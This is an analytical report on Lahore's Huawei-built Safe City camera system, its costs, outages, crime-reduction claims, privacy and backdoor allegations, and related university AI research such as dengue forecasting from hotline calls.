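# Lahore's Huawei-built Safe City surveillance and university AI research

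## The Huawei contract, the Lahore command centre and the spread to other Punjab cities

Lahore is the capital of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and the country's second-largest city after Karachi. Its police have a network of about 8,000 street cameras, which the Chinese company Huawei began installing in 2016, and a control room where officers watch the footage and answer emergency calls. The project is called Safe City, also the name under which Huawei sells such systems in dozens of countries. Punjab has since built smaller versions in its other cities. Two universities in Lahore, the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and the Information Technology University, do AI research. Researchers and officials also try to measure and forecast the city's winter smog with machine learning.

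The Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA) runs the cameras. The province set it up by ordinance in 2015, mainly in response to terrorism, and an Act followed in 2016. The PSCA's *Hiring of Legal Consultancy Firm* (2024) gives the authority's goal as "monitoring and curtailing terrorism" through a command and communications system. Ahmed (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of “Safe City” Initiatives in Pakistan*, traces the country's first Safe City, in Islamabad, to the 2008 bombing of the Marriott Hotel there. When Shahbaz Sharif, then Punjab's chief minister, presented the Lahore contract, he also cited extremism and street crime as reasons. The plans included traffic control too.

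### The contract and its price

Huawei and the provincial government signed the contract on 20 May 2016. According to The Express Tribune's *Safe Cities* (2016), the company was to put up 8,023 cameras across the city and mount 800 more on police vehicles. Sharif said Huawei had made the lowest bid and saved the province up to Rs4 billion. He also promised that Rawalpindi, Faisalabad, Gujranwala and Multan would have the same system before his term ended in 2018, but the province delivered it only years later.

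The first cameras were due to start operating in October 2016, to watch the city's main procession in the Islamic month of Muharram. The finished control room, the Punjab Police Integrated Command, Control and Communication Centre (PPIC3), opened in January 2018. Pakistan Today's *Punjab govt, Huawei inaugurate Lahore Safe City Project* credits Huawei with planning, designing and building it, on a platform of 25 software products. Arup, a British engineering firm that advised PSCA alongside the Pakistani consultancy NESPAK, also claims to have designed the integrated system.

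Published prices run from $84.7 million to $150 million, but they do not all cover the same thing. The firmest figure is the Rs12 billion that Usman (2016), in *Increased security*, reported for the Huawei contract, including operation and maintenance. Ahmed converts this to about $100 million, but at the original agreement's rate of Rs104 to the dollar it would be nearer $115 million. *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety* (Anwar, Waqar and colleagues, 2021) gives $84.7 million for a 2016 command-centre contract, without making clear whether this includes the cameras, and $135 million for the whole Lahore project. The highest figure for the project, $150 million, comes from *Use of Technology to Fight Crimes in Lahore and Karachi* (Feroze, 2024), a study by a Pakistani civil servant using PSCA data. The study does not itemise the sum. Buildings, advisers and later additions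 could account for the gap between the contract and project figures, but this is a guess. Feroze puts the additional cost of running the system at Rs3.67 billion a year, including Rs782 million for maintenance.

Biometric Update's *Pakistan safe city project stalls* reports that the contract also led to a lawsuit in California, in which a local partner accuses Huawei of stealing its technology and pressing it to build a backdoor.

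### From the street to the control room

Pictures from fixed cameras travel by optical fibre to the PPIC3, in a police compound called Qurban Lines. Arup gives the length of the fibre network as 2,000 kilometres, while Feroze gives it as 1,800. A private 4G network serves mobile equipment, so an officer in the field can stream video from a handset to an operator's console.

The Punjab Information Technology Board (PITB), the provincial government's software agency, describes how the feeds were meant to be handled in *Integrated Command, Control and Communication Center*. A receiving unit would record them and pass them to a monitoring suite, where operators would view them at workstations or on a video wall. Software in the suite would look for incidents in the footage, and a separate system would read and store number plates. Arup says 400 staff monitor the cameras.

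Calls to Helpline 15, the police emergency number, arrive in the same building. They go first to a call centre and then to dispatchers, who can see where the police vehicles are and send one. Feroze says the aim is to cut the response time from 20 minutes to between seven and nine. Camera operators can also alert the local police themselves when they see something suspicious.

Recorded footage takes longer to obtain. An investigating officer has to come to the PPIC3 in person, hand in his mobile phone at reception and submit a copy of the First Information Report (FIR), the document Pakistani police use to register a crime. A PSCA officer then searches for the footage and, if he finds any, supplies it on a CD. The authority requires this procedure to protect the chain of custody, so that a court can trust that nobody altered the recording.

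Sources give different camera counts. Feroze lists 8,000 cameras, 1,200 cameras for automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) and 600 for facial recognition, but it is unclear whether the 8,000 includes the other two groups. An internal document that Dawn obtained in 2022 listed 7,678 installed cameras and about 1,000 for facial recognition.

ANPR software reads the plate in a picture and stores it as text with the time and place. If the text matches an entry on a list of wanted vehicles, the control room can follow the vehicle from camera to camera. If the cameras catch a traffic offence, such as driving through a red light, PSCA uses the plate to identify the registered owner and sends a fine called an e-challan. The system issued 1.98 million e-challans in 2020, and drivers paid Rs192.73 million on them, or roughly Rs97 per fine issued. Ahmed points out that these totals don't show whether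 enforcement is working, because PSCA did not say how many fines drivers paid or how many offences the cameras missed. Anwar and colleagues report that the cameras of 2016 could not read a plate design from 2006, so PSCA and the vehicle registration department began looking for a new standard plate.

### What a face match is worth

Faces are harder to match than number plates because there is no text to compare. The software converts the face in the picture and the face in each stored photograph into strings of numbers, then scores how similar the strings are. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert. Two photographs of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers, and photographs of two strangers can produce similar ones, so every practical threshold lets some wrong matches through and misses some right ones.

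Suppose, as an invented example, that the system makes one million comparisons between passers-by on a busy street and photographs of wanted people, and wrongly reports a match in 0.01% of them. That produces 100 false alerts. If ten wanted people walk past and the system recognises eight, officers get 108 alerts, of which 8 (about 7%) are right. A stricter threshold might lower the false-match rate to 0.001%, which leaves ten false alerts. If the system then recognises only six of the ten wanted people, 6 of the 16 alerts (about 38%) are right, and it misses the other four people.

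None of these numbers describes Lahore. As of October 2026, PSCA had not explained how its identification system works or how often it produces a wrong match (Dogar, 2026, *Safe City Credits AI For Bank Robbery Arrest Within Three Hours*). Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of its alerts are correct.

The number of stored photographs matters as much as the threshold. Feroze says Lahore's cameras work with the police Criminal Record Office database, and Anwar and colleagues add that PSCA can look up addresses and biometric data held by NADRA, the national identity authority. A later system in Rawalpindi, Faisalabad and Gujranwala searches far more widely. The Nation listed 16 million records from the driving licence branch, 1.8 million crime records, 1.3 million from citizen service centres and 300,000 from prisons. Only about 11% of these 19.4 million records come from the crime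 and prison files. At the hypothetical rate of 0.01%, searching all of them for one face would return about 1,940 wrong people, so a usable system needs a much stricter threshold, a short list of wanted people, or an officer who checks a few top-ranked candidates. PITB, which built the later system, has not said which of these it uses.

### Outages and the quarrel over maintenance

A large part of the Lahore camera network has been out of service for much of its existence. Ahmed writes that nearly half the cameras were out of order in 2020 because of a dispute with Huawei. Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* (2021) reported an average of 40% out of order. Its sources inside the PPIC3 blamed poor maintenance by PSCA. They also said that the facial recognition software was not in use, that none of the cameras on police vehicles worked, and that several outlying areas had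 lost the 4G signal, so officers were coordinating on private phones. PSCA's managing director, Kamran Khan, blamed power cuts and said about 5,000 of the 8,000 cameras were working. The low point may have been January 2022, when an official told Dawn (2022) that nearly 2,000 cameras were working after rain and power failures had taken 92 4G towers offline.

According to the document from September 2022, 2,500 of the 7,678 cameras were not working. Almost all the facial recognition cameras were down, as were 64 of the 66 electronic message signs for drivers. By then Khan was blaming the contractor, telling Ilyas (2022), in *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*, that the company had signed a five-year maintenance and repair agreement and then reneged on it. This is PSCA's account, and complaints from its own staff a year earlier suggest that the contractor was not the only problem.

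The two sides reached a settlement on 1 December 2022. Dawn (2022) reported that Huawei would supply the hardware and software at its own expense, the province would pay nothing extra, and the old exchange rate of Rs104 to the dollar would stand. Huawei's engineers were to have everything running in about four months, but in June 2023 the provincial police chief was still waiting for a ship carrying the equipment, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). He promised 6,500 working cameras by 14 August and said that the facial recognition software was running again. Three weeks later, a PSCA spokesperson told Dawn (2023) that the software had yet to be reactivated.

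By Feroze's count, 5,259 of the 8,000 cameras (66%) were working on 1 June 2024, compared with 67% in September 2022. The number changes daily, and some of the cameras that Huawei repaired may have failed again for other reasons. In February 2024 the Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA) invited contractors to repair fibre, traffic and power equipment in Lahore, in its *Pre-Qualification Document for Procurement of Services for the Restoration of Damages* (2024). Still, the settlement had not produced a lasting rise in the number of working cameras. PSCA told Feroze that it was replacing the dead cameras under a new arrangement, and in September 2024 it was looking for a law firm to advise on its settlement with Huawei.

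### Who built the other cities' systems

By the end of 2022, only Kasur and Nankana Sahib, two smaller places near Lahore, had systems of their own. The rest of the province got a different model, which PSCA calls Smart Safe Cities. Feroze describes it as cheaper and easier to extend, with software that PITB developed locally to reduce dependence on foreign companies.

The main builder is the National Radio and Telecommunication Corporation (NRTC), a Pakistani state company. Radio Pakistan's *PSCA, NRTC agree to implement smart safe city project in 18 cities* (2024) reports that NRTC signed the agreement in March 2024, with completion due that year. PSCA reported those 18 cities finished in November 2025. At the end of December, it signed an agreement with NRTC for 98 tehsils (sub-districts), with a deadline of 31 December 2026. Business Recorder's *‘Smart Safe Cities’ project extended to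 98 tehsils of Punjab* (2026) reports that a second phase of 19 cities was due by March 2026.

Rawalpindi, Faisalabad and Gujranwala used a different arrangement, in which the Punjab Information Technology Board (PITB) ran the projects. PITB (2024) lists the Frontier Works Organization, the army's construction arm, among the parties involved in Gujranwala and Rawalpindi. PITB also says it developed the face and number-plate recognition itself.

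Huawei's role in Lahore is well documented, but the agreements for the newer cities name Pakistani state bodies. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* describes the cameras in Lahore, Karachi, Islamabad and other Punjab cities collectively as a collaboration with Huawei, which is too broad on this evidence. NRTC may still buy the cameras for the newer cities from Huawei or another company, and its announcements with PSCA do not name a manufacturer.

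By June 2026 the province had 17,000 cameras in 43 cities, with their feeds joined at PSCA's headquarters, according to CW Pakistan's *Punjab Safe Cities Completes 17000 Camera Network Across All Districts* (2026). If that total includes Lahore's roughly 8,000 cameras, the capital still has almost half. Chief Minister Maryam Nawaz Sharif formally opened the network on 14 August. The newer systems are much smaller and cost less. Independent News Pakistan's *Camera installation will be completed across all districts in Punjab* (2025) puts the first two phases at Rs5.18 billion and Rs5.64 billion, together less than the 2016 contract for Lahore alone, even before accounting for the rupee's large fall in value since then. PSCA plans more than 10,000 further cameras in the tehsils. It is also connecting private cameras and says it has mapped 2.5 million of them.

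### The newer functions

PSCA has added AI functions quickly since 2024, but there is little evidence that they work. One of the first, introduced in January 2024, spots motorcyclists without helmets and issues fines of Rs2,000, according to the OECD's *Punjab deploys AI traffic cameras to enforce helmet laws* (2024). Similar software targets air pollution by picking out vehicles that give off smoke.

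The original plan for Lahore included crime prediction, but Feroze found in 2024 that nobody had built it yet. In September 2025 PSCA introduced Punjab Emergency AI, which, according to the Blavatnik School, combines three years of FIRs with camera feeds to find places where crime is likely, so that commanders can plan patrols around them. Feroze notes that Pakistani police are often reluctant to register crimes because their superiors judge them by the totals. A program trained on FIRs therefore predicts where police will file reports, which may not be where most crime happens. A fair test would compare the program's forecasts with later crimes and with a simple map of the previous year's hotspots, but PSCA's announcements include no such comparison.

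Digital Rights Foundation's *AI Systems to Assist Lahore Police in Predicting Crimes* (2025) also reports that PSCA had upgraded more than 8,000 Lahore cameras with AI tools for "facial detection". Detection means finding a face in an image. Identifying the person also requires matching that face to a known one, so the upgrade does not by itself mean that the cameras can identify people.

"Talk to Camera", introduced in December 2025, lets an officer type or speak a request in ordinary language and have software search the feeds for, say, smoke or an overflowing dumpster. Shahzad (2025), in *Punjab launches AI-powered smart city system to enhance public safety*, reports that PSCA first tried it on open manholes in Lahore and Sheikhupura, after an incident in the town of Lodhran. Officials called the results successful but gave no figures for manholes found, missed or wrongly reported.

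Two larger launches followed on 5 September 2026, when the chief minister opened an "AI Hub" for the province and an intelligence fusion centre that is to pool information from the police and other security agencies. APP's *AI-enabled intelligence system to strengthen Punjab’s security response* quotes her hopes for earlier warnings and faster responses to terrorism. Such TV's *Punjab to launch AI-driven intelligence fusion threat assessment centre* had earlier reported that the first phase would cost more than Rs13 billion and include data centres, command vans and drones.

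The chief minister said at the same event that police already had body cameras. But ten days later, an official statement described a rollout that was only beginning in Lahore, where police stations were still getting the docking points. The cameras can recognise faces and read number plates, and they have an emergency button, according to The Express Tribune's *Lahore police to begin using body-worn cameras after training* (2026). Control rooms can watch live, and recordings transfer automatically when an officer docks the camera at the end of a shift. The government hopes the cameras will also curb police corruption, but that depends on rules it has not announced. According to The Lahore Times' *Punjab Police Get Body-Worn Cameras First Time, Rollout Starts in Lahore* (2026), the statement did not include the number of cameras, how long police would keep the recordings, who could see them,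 or whether citizens could ask for footage of their own encounters.

Dunya News' *Punjab Safe Cities Authority achieves global milestone in artificial intelligence* reports that PSCA is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for face matches or crime forecasts.

PSCA's strongest example in favour of the system is from October 2026, when local police asked it to identify a man who had robbed a bank in Lahore's South Cantonment of Rs1 million at gunpoint. PSCA says its AI system and cameras identified him and the direction he had gone, and that police caught a suspect at a checkpoint within three hours. Dogar, who reported the arrest, treats it as a real result but notes that PSCA is the only source for this account and does not say how many robberies it has failed to solve with its cameras.

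## Effects on crime, and the privacy and security objections

The few studies of whether Lahore's cameras reduce crime have found at most a small or temporary effect, although officials credit the cameras with a very large fall. PSCA said in March 2026 that cameras and AI had helped to cut crime by about 74%, according to APP's *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc* (2026). In August, when the chief minister opened the province-wide network, officials estimated the reduction at 80%, according to The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026). Similar claims go back years. The Express Tribune's *Advanced surveillance keeps crime at bay in Lahore* cites police sources for a 50% fall after the first 8,000 cameras were installed, and Daily Times' *Lahore crime rate drops by 50% in 2024, says police report* (2025) gives the same percentage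 for a later period.

### What the 74% measures

PSCA compared 4,272 crimes in January 2025 with 1,108 in February 2026, a drop of 74%. February is three days shorter, so the daily rate fell by about 71%. PSCA's counts for March and December 2025 show a similar drop, from 4,522 to 1,264.

It is less clear which crimes PSCA counted. Feroze reports that Lahore police registered 365,330 cases of all kinds in 2023, or about 30,400 a month. PSCA's starting figure is a seventh of that, so it probably covers street and property crime rather than all crime. Types of crime don't always rise and fall together. When Ahmed compared PSCA's earlier claims with government data in 2021, murders, rapes, abductions, burglaries and car snatchings had fallen, but other serious and violent crimes had risen. The 80% claim is even harder to check because the officials gave no starting date or counts.

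Both announcements also credited the ordinary police and the Crime Control Department, another part of the police. If the department arrested or deterred offenders, crime could have fallen without the cameras. Officials did not describe the department's methods or say how many arrests it made, so their figures cannot be used to work out how much each contributed.

The police may also have registered fewer of the crimes that people reported. Calls to Helpline 15 are a partial check on this, because residents make them whether or not an officer later files an FIR. In 2024, property-crime calls fell by 13% and robbery calls by 14%, according to Punjab Police's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority 2024 Report* (2024). Police reported a much larger fall of 50% in serious crime for the first half of that year. The figures cover different offences and periods, but the gap is large enough that the 2025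 and 2026 claims should be checked against call totals. The provincial police chief, Usman Anwar, said all police stations in the city were registering crimes freely.

### Ten years of registered street crime

Feroze's study covers the years before the recent fall. It compares street crime in Lahore and Karachi, which had about 2,000 police cameras but no integrated Safe City system.

| Year | Street crimes registered, Lahore | Street crimes registered, Karachi | Lahore cases with PSCA evidence |
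|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,687 | 23,160 | – |
| 2015 | 3,908 | 23,876 | – |
| 2016 | 4,043 | 18,502 | – |
| 2017 | 2,768 | 17,399 | – |
| 2018 | 3,577 | 17,421 | 455 (12.7%) |
| 2019 | 4,220 | 21,258 | 575 (13.6%) |
| 2020 | 4,038 | 23,804 | 557 (13.8%) |
| 2021 | 14,751 | 29,173 | 884 (6.0%) |
| 2022 | 23,762 | 33,503 | 2,097 (8.8%) |
| 2023 | 35,573 | 35,689 | 2,596 (7.3%) |

Registered street crime in Lahore rose almost tenfold between 2018, when the control room opened, and 2023, while in Karachi it roughly doubled. Feroze concludes that the Safe City had no impact on street crime, but these totals cannot support a firm conclusion either way.

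The study uses an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from the years before a measure and checks whether later years depart from it. Feroze has only four yearly totals from before the opening and six from after it. A straight line through the first four slopes down by about 260 cases a year, but without 2017 it slopes up by about 180, so whether cases should have been expected to fall or rise without the cameras depends on that one year. Feroze uses January 2018 as the starting date, but the first cameras were due to go live in October 2016, so the 32% drop in 2017 may belong to the camera period.

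Feroze also assumes that everything else stayed constant, which it did not. Registered street crime rose by 265% in Lahore in 2021, compared with 23% in Karachi. Police probably began to register more of the crimes people reported, since robbers are unlikely to have become almost four times as active within a year. Feroze warns that the totals show registered crime, not actual crime. Punjab Police says that under the PSCA system officers now register FIRs from verified helpline calls. If that practice began around 2021, PSCA's call centre may have produced part of the increase, but the police have not said when the change took place.

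The same problem affects the recent fall. At the February 2026 rate, Lahore would have about 13,300 cases a year, more than three times the street-crime total for 2020. PSCA and Feroze may not count the same offences, but even if they do, it would be odd to conclude that the city was three times as dangerous as in 2020.

### What the helpline calls show

Tariq and colleagues also used an interrupted time series, but avoided the problem with FIRs by using calls to Helpline 15. They found a statistically significant short-run fall in street crime but no long-run reduction. They suggest this was because the police used the technology badly or because the cameras covered only a few major roads. The long outages could also have worn away an early deterrent effect.

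This is better evidence than the yearly totals, but emergency calls are also a biased measure of crime. J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials of public policy, reports that only 8% of survey respondents had heard of PSCA's emergency number. If more people learned the number over the following years, calls would have risen even with crime unchanged, which could have hidden a lasting benefit from the cameras.

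As evidence for the cameras, police say that crime rose on the outskirts of Lahore but not in areas with cameras, according to The News International's *Living under smart surveillance*. The cameras may have deterred crime, but offenders may also have moved a few streets away, or crime may have risen because the outskirts grew. Feroze says new neighbourhoods there have grown faster than the camera network. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need monthly calls by neighbourhood and a record of which cameras were working. Researchers could also test whether cameras deter crime by studying the province's newer systems, which opened in different cities at different times.

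A thesis from the University of Management and Technology in Lahore, *Safe City Authority Role in the Prevention and Detection of Crime*, also found little effect on crime prevention.

### Why investigators left the footage unused

Cameras can help solve crimes even if they don't deter them. PSCA supplied evidence in 455 street-crime cases in 2018 and 2,596 in 2023, almost six times as many. Feroze stresses that the share of cases with PSCA evidence fell, but that was because registered crime grew even faster. These figures don't show how many of the cases ended in arrest or conviction.

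Many investigators never ask PSCA for footage. Feroze surveyed 100 of them, drawn from all 84 of Lahore's police stations, about their reasons. The most common was workload (42%), followed by PSCA's cumbersome procedures (28%), broken cameras (13%), crimes outside the cameras' coverage (9%) and other reasons (8%).

Police records support the complaint about workload. In 2023 Lahore had 2,134 investigators with about 171 cases each. That left roughly two days per case, while the law allows 14. The police's own standard sets a yearly maximum of 20 serious cases, 40 ordinary ones and 70 under local and special laws, so an officer with the maximum of each would have 130.

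In the officers' view, repairing the cameras would therefore remove only one of the smaller obstacles. An officer who never visits the control room is also unlikely to learn whether the camera he needed was broken. Feroze recommends that PSCA accept requests online and send footage to verified email or WhatsApp accounts, which would cost far less than new cameras.

### Leaks, and who can see the data

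Some of the footage has leaked. Ali writes in *Life under Big Brother's watch* that pictures and videos of couples in cars began to circulate on social media around 2019, and newspapers reported that most came from PSCA's cameras in Lahore. In 2019, thieves also took the records of thousands of people from a PITB server linked to PSCA and sold them through Facebook groups. The records reportedly included identity-card details, family information, criminal records, hotel stays and mobile phone use.

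Kamran Khan, PSCA's head, declined to tell Ali whether the authority was doing anything to prevent misuse of camera footage. According to Ahmed, it did have data regulations from 2016, which had gaps. In 2020, after the leaks, it added privacy procedures on how staff may use, share and handle data. Ahmed considers both inadequate without a national law behind them, and notes that no framework explained where the Safe City authorities would store data or how they would make decisions about it.

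Khan was more open about the intelligence agencies, saying that they and the armed forces could obtain information from PSCA's women's safety app whenever they needed it. The app asks for a woman's name, address, phone number, identity-card number and location. Khan acknowledged that there was "still a long way to go" in stopping intelligence officials from interfering in PSCA's affairs. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a separate system that lets the armed forces and the Inter-Services Intelligence agency tap calls, text messages and browsing records from telecom companies.

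Ordinary people cannot see what PSCA holds about them. Khan defended this by saying that the information concerns law and order and national security. Police have good reasons to withhold details of live investigations, but his argument would also keep people from seeing their own records. Yasir Latif Hamdani, an Islamabad barrister, told Ali that after the abductions of the police officer Tahir Dawar and the journalist Matiullah Jan, several people tried to get camera records from the capital's Safe City that might show what had happened. They failed, he said, because the law on access to information exempts intelligence and security bodies.

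Critics also fear that police will use the cameras against protesters. The Human Rights Research Center's *Digital Policing in Pakistan* (2026) argues that people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify them later. It reports that control rooms in Islamabad and other cities have monitored protests, religious processions and other large events. Surveillance can also protect a crowd, and one of the Lahore system's first tasks was to guard a religious procession. The center names no protester in Lahore whom police identified or arrested through the cameras. Its stronger point is that police have published no guidelines on when they may use facial recognition, how far back they may trace a person's movements, or when they may track a political gathering.

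### A missing law

Pakistan still had no general data protection law or independent regulator in March 2026, according to the Human Rights Research Center. The center argues that the constitution's protection of dignity and privacy extends to public places where a person reasonably expects privacy. It also interprets international standards as requiring a clear law for surveillance, advance approval from a judge or another independent body, and a remedy for people the state has watched unlawfully.

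The government's Personal Data Protection Bill of 2023 would create a national commission and require organisations to report data breaches. Such a law might not restrain PSCA. The draft that Ali discussed in 2021 borrowed much from the European Union's data protection regulation but gave state institutions many exemptions. If the final law keeps them, it could restrict a supermarket's use of cameras more than the police's. Dogar noted in October 2026 that PSCA had not disclosed how long it keeps footage of ordinary people or who audits its use.

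Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani campaign group, objects to the project's idea of safety. It argues that most people would call a public space safe if it welcomed everyone, whereas the Safe City offers more policing. Privacy International's *From smart cities to safe cities* supports this analysis and argues that without transparency, oversight and limits on power, new technology deepens existing abuses. Ahmed adds that street cameras are suited to tackling robbery and terrorism but do little about domestic violence.

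PSCA has since added services that address part of this criticism, including panic buttons in public places and a virtual police station for women. The chief minister said the virtual station had helped 1.1 million women by August 2026, but she did not explain what counted as help.

### The lawsuit over a backdoor

Suspicions about Huawei's access to the data began soon after the control room opened. Ali writes that PSCA's documents described an extra card inside the cameras, through which Huawei was receiving information without telling the Pakistani authorities. Independent sources could not confirm or deny this, and Khan would not comment.

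The California lawsuit contains a more detailed allegation. Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small software company, filed it in August 2021 in federal court in the Central District of California (case 8:21-cv-01330). Huawei had hired BES in 2016 to help with the Lahore bid, which the complaint values at $150 million. BES says it wrote eight software systems for the project, including programs to monitor social media and manage drones.

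In the commercial part of its case, BES alleges that Huawei demanded its confidential designs for testing in China, never returned them, failed to pay for some of the software and misused BES's trade secrets in other Safe City projects, according to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan*.

The backdoor allegation concerns the Data Exchange System, a program that combined identity-card, tax, criminal and foreigner-registration records for the police. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site that carried the Wall Street Journal's account, gives BES's version. In 2017 Huawei told BES to install a duplicate of the system in the Chinese city of Suzhou, with direct access to the Lahore data. BES asked Huawei by email to get written approval from the PPIC3 first. Huawei replied that a test needed no approval and threatened to withhold payment and end BES's contracts.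 Huawei later said it had the approval but refused to show proof, and BES went ahead.

Huawei accepts that it set up a separate version of the Lahore system in China. It says this was a test copy, "physically isolated from the customer's live network", from which it could not have extracted live data. It also says there is no evidence that it ever put a backdoor in its products. The dispute is about whether the copy was connected to Lahore. Adrian Nish, a security specialist at BAE Systems, said that suppliers often build duplicates for testing but should never connect them to the real system. The email supports BES's claim that it worried about permission, but it cannot show that data left Pakistan. Network records from the time might settle the dispute.

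Khan said that his staff at PSCA were examining the accusations, had asked Huawei for an explanation and had "put a data security check on Huawei", but had so far found no evidence of stolen data. He did not describe the check. PSCA had chosen Huawei and still needed the company for repairs, so it had reasons to hope that the check would find nothing.

Huawei had already begun arbitration against BES over their contracts, in Islamabad in September 2018, and had won an interim order, according to BOL News' *No evidence Huawei ever implanted any backdoor in its products*. That order does not decide whether a backdoor existed. BES had also sued Huawei in Pakistan. By 2021 BES was no longer operating and had no revenue, so it had a strong financial interest in winning. The outcome of the California case is unclear, and the backdoor remains an allegation.

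### Do people prefer security to privacy?

Supporters of the cameras can point to *The trade-off between security and privacy* (Apostolakis, Badunenko and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in Multan and Rawalpindi and found a strong overall preference for security in the 915 questionnaires retained. Older people in Multan favoured security more than younger people did, but age made no clear difference in Rawalpindi. Neither city had a camera system yet, so respondents were judging a proposal without having experienced it.

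The result depends on how the researchers turned answers into preferences. People answered each question on a scale from 1 to 4. A group of police officers then decided how much each question counted towards security and how much towards privacy. The question on the number of cameras counted half towards each, and the one on daily exposure to cameras counted 20% towards security and 80% towards privacy. The three questions on preventing crime, helping after a crime and reducing crime counted only towards security. A higher answer raised a person's security score, S, if the question counted towards security, and lowered their privacy score, P, if it counted towards privacy.

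The model assumes that a person's wellbeing is ln S + β ln P, where S is security and P is privacy. If β is below 1, the person values security more than privacy. The researchers estimated β by measuring how ln S changes with ln P across respondents and reversing the sign, which gave 0.556 for Multan and 0.583 for Rawalpindi.

But three of the answers count toward both scores, in opposite directions, so asking for more cameras automatically raises S and lowers P. If everyone had ticked boxes at random, β would still be about 0.2 with the published weights, ignoring an adjustment for the features people ranked as most important. That counts as a preference for security in the model. If half the people answered 2 to everything and the other half answered 3, β would be exactly 1. Values like 0.556 and 0.583 could therefore come from a mixture of careless answers and a habit of choosing high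 or low numbers, without any preference for security.

Apostolakis and colleagues say their conclusions held when they changed the weights, and when they built the scores from people's choices between two cards describing different policies. Changing the weights does not remove the overlap as long as any answer still counts towards both scores. The card test might be more informative, but its results are available only on request. The paper is also inconsistent about β. A value below 1 means a preference for security in the model section but a preference for privacy in the methods section. The conclusions use the first meaning.

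The sample is also weak, because the team used convenience sampling, questioning people who were easy to reach, and 67% of those in Rawalpindi were graduates. One of the four authors, the police officer Akbar Nasir Khan, had been PSCA's chief operations officer, as Gulf News' *Technology to help Lahore tackle crime, terrorism* shows. So police officers helped write the questions, set the weights and interpret the answers in a study of whether the public wanted a police camera system.

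## AI research at LUMS and the Information Technology University

At Lahore's universities, officials have also taken part in research on their own systems. LUMS is private, and the province founded the public Information Technology University (ITU) in 2013. The closest link between research and government was Umar Saif, a computer scientist who ran both ITU and the Punjab Information Technology Board (PITB) for almost six years. PITB later built software for some of the newer camera networks.

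Saif had studied and taught at LUMS. He became PITB's chairman in November 2011, according to Academia Magazine, and the province named him ITU's first vice-chancellor on 19 January 2013, according to Dawn. ITU's charter passed two months later. Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, writes that his government post helped him found the university because he worked directly under the chief minister, Shahbaz Sharif, who also wanted a university. From November 2016 he could attend cabinet meetings as Sharif's adviser, according to PITB's *Dr. Umar Saif Status Notified As Advisor to Chief Minister Punjab* (2016). His term at ITU ended in January 2017, but he stayed on as acting vice-chancellor. He lost the PITB and ITU posts in November 2018, although he had ranked first in a recent evaluation of candidates to lead public universities, according to The Express Tribune's *Dr Umar Saif steps down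 as PITB chairman* (2018).

The two jobs gave ITU's researchers access to government records that few academics could have obtained, such as calls to a health hotline and the home addresses of hospital patients. They also meant that Saif helped evaluate systems his own agency ran.

### Forecasting dengue from telephone calls

A 2011 epidemic of dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, infected more than 21,000 people in Punjab, most of them in Lahore, and killed more than 350. Paper hospital reports took weeks to compile, so officials learned too late where the disease was spreading. That September the province opened a free hotline where callers could ask whether their symptoms looked like dengue, find a hospital bed, request insecticide spraying or report stagnant water. During outbreaks, up to 100 operators handled as many as 5,000 calls a day.

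*Fine-grained dengue forecasting using telephone triage services* (Abdur Rehman, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2016) used these calls to forecast the number of suspected dengue patients in each of Lahore's ten towns two or three weeks ahead. The towns are administrative divisions with a median area of 57 square kilometres, so the forecasts were much coarser than the "block-level" ones the paper mentions. Saif co-wrote the paper with researchers from New York University and the University of Washington.

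The two-week model can be written as

log S(w+2, l) = f(C(w, l), A(w, l), H(w), T(w), R(w)).

S is the number of suspected cases in town l two weeks after week w. C is the number of calls about dengue symptoms from that town, and A is the number of public awareness seminars held there. H, T and R are the citywide average humidity, temperature and rainfall. Hospitals counted patients as suspected cases if they had at least three symptoms from an official list and a doctor ordered a laboratory test.

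The model includes the seminars because people call more when they have heard of the hotline. During the first peak of cases in 2013, health workers held few seminars and the hotline received few calls. During the second peak, both seminars and calls increased. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from internet searches, had no such correction and missed the peak of the 2013 American flu season by 140%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Telephone Hotline Data Forecasts Dengue Outbreaks Three Weeks Ahead*. Calls to Helpline 15 are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on how many people know about the line.

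To find f, the researchers trained a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree reaches a forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a town made more than a certain number of calls, and the forest averages the 500 answers. Its results for the median town were:

| Model | Weeks ahead | Correlation with actual cases | Typical error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
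| Calls, seminars and weather | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Calls, seminars and weather | 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus current patient numbers | 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus current patient numbers | 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Weather only | 2 | 0.51 | 1.14 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasts and cases rose and fell exactly together. If the researchers used natural logarithms, an error of 0.80 means that the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2, so when it predicted 20 patients, the actual number could easily be 9 or 45. Such forecasts may still be accurate enough to decide which town to spray first.

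The test was also easier than real forecasting. The researchers had 1,030 data points from 2012 and 2013, one for each town and week. They split these at random into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. When the model made a forecast for one town, its training data therefore usually included that town's figures for the weeks just before and after, as well as figures for most of the other towns in the same week. Since all ten towns share the same weather readings, the model could in effect identify the week from its weather and use the other towns' case numbers, which would not be available when forecasting the future. The weather-only model could not do this because the researchers fitted it to each town separately, which may partly explain why it did so much worse.

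Training the model on 2012 data and testing it on 2013 data would have been fairer. The paper also does not compare the model with the simplest forecast, that a town will have as many patients in two weeks as it has now. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system predicted dozens of spikes between 2012 and 2015, but the paper includes no record of forecasts made in advance.

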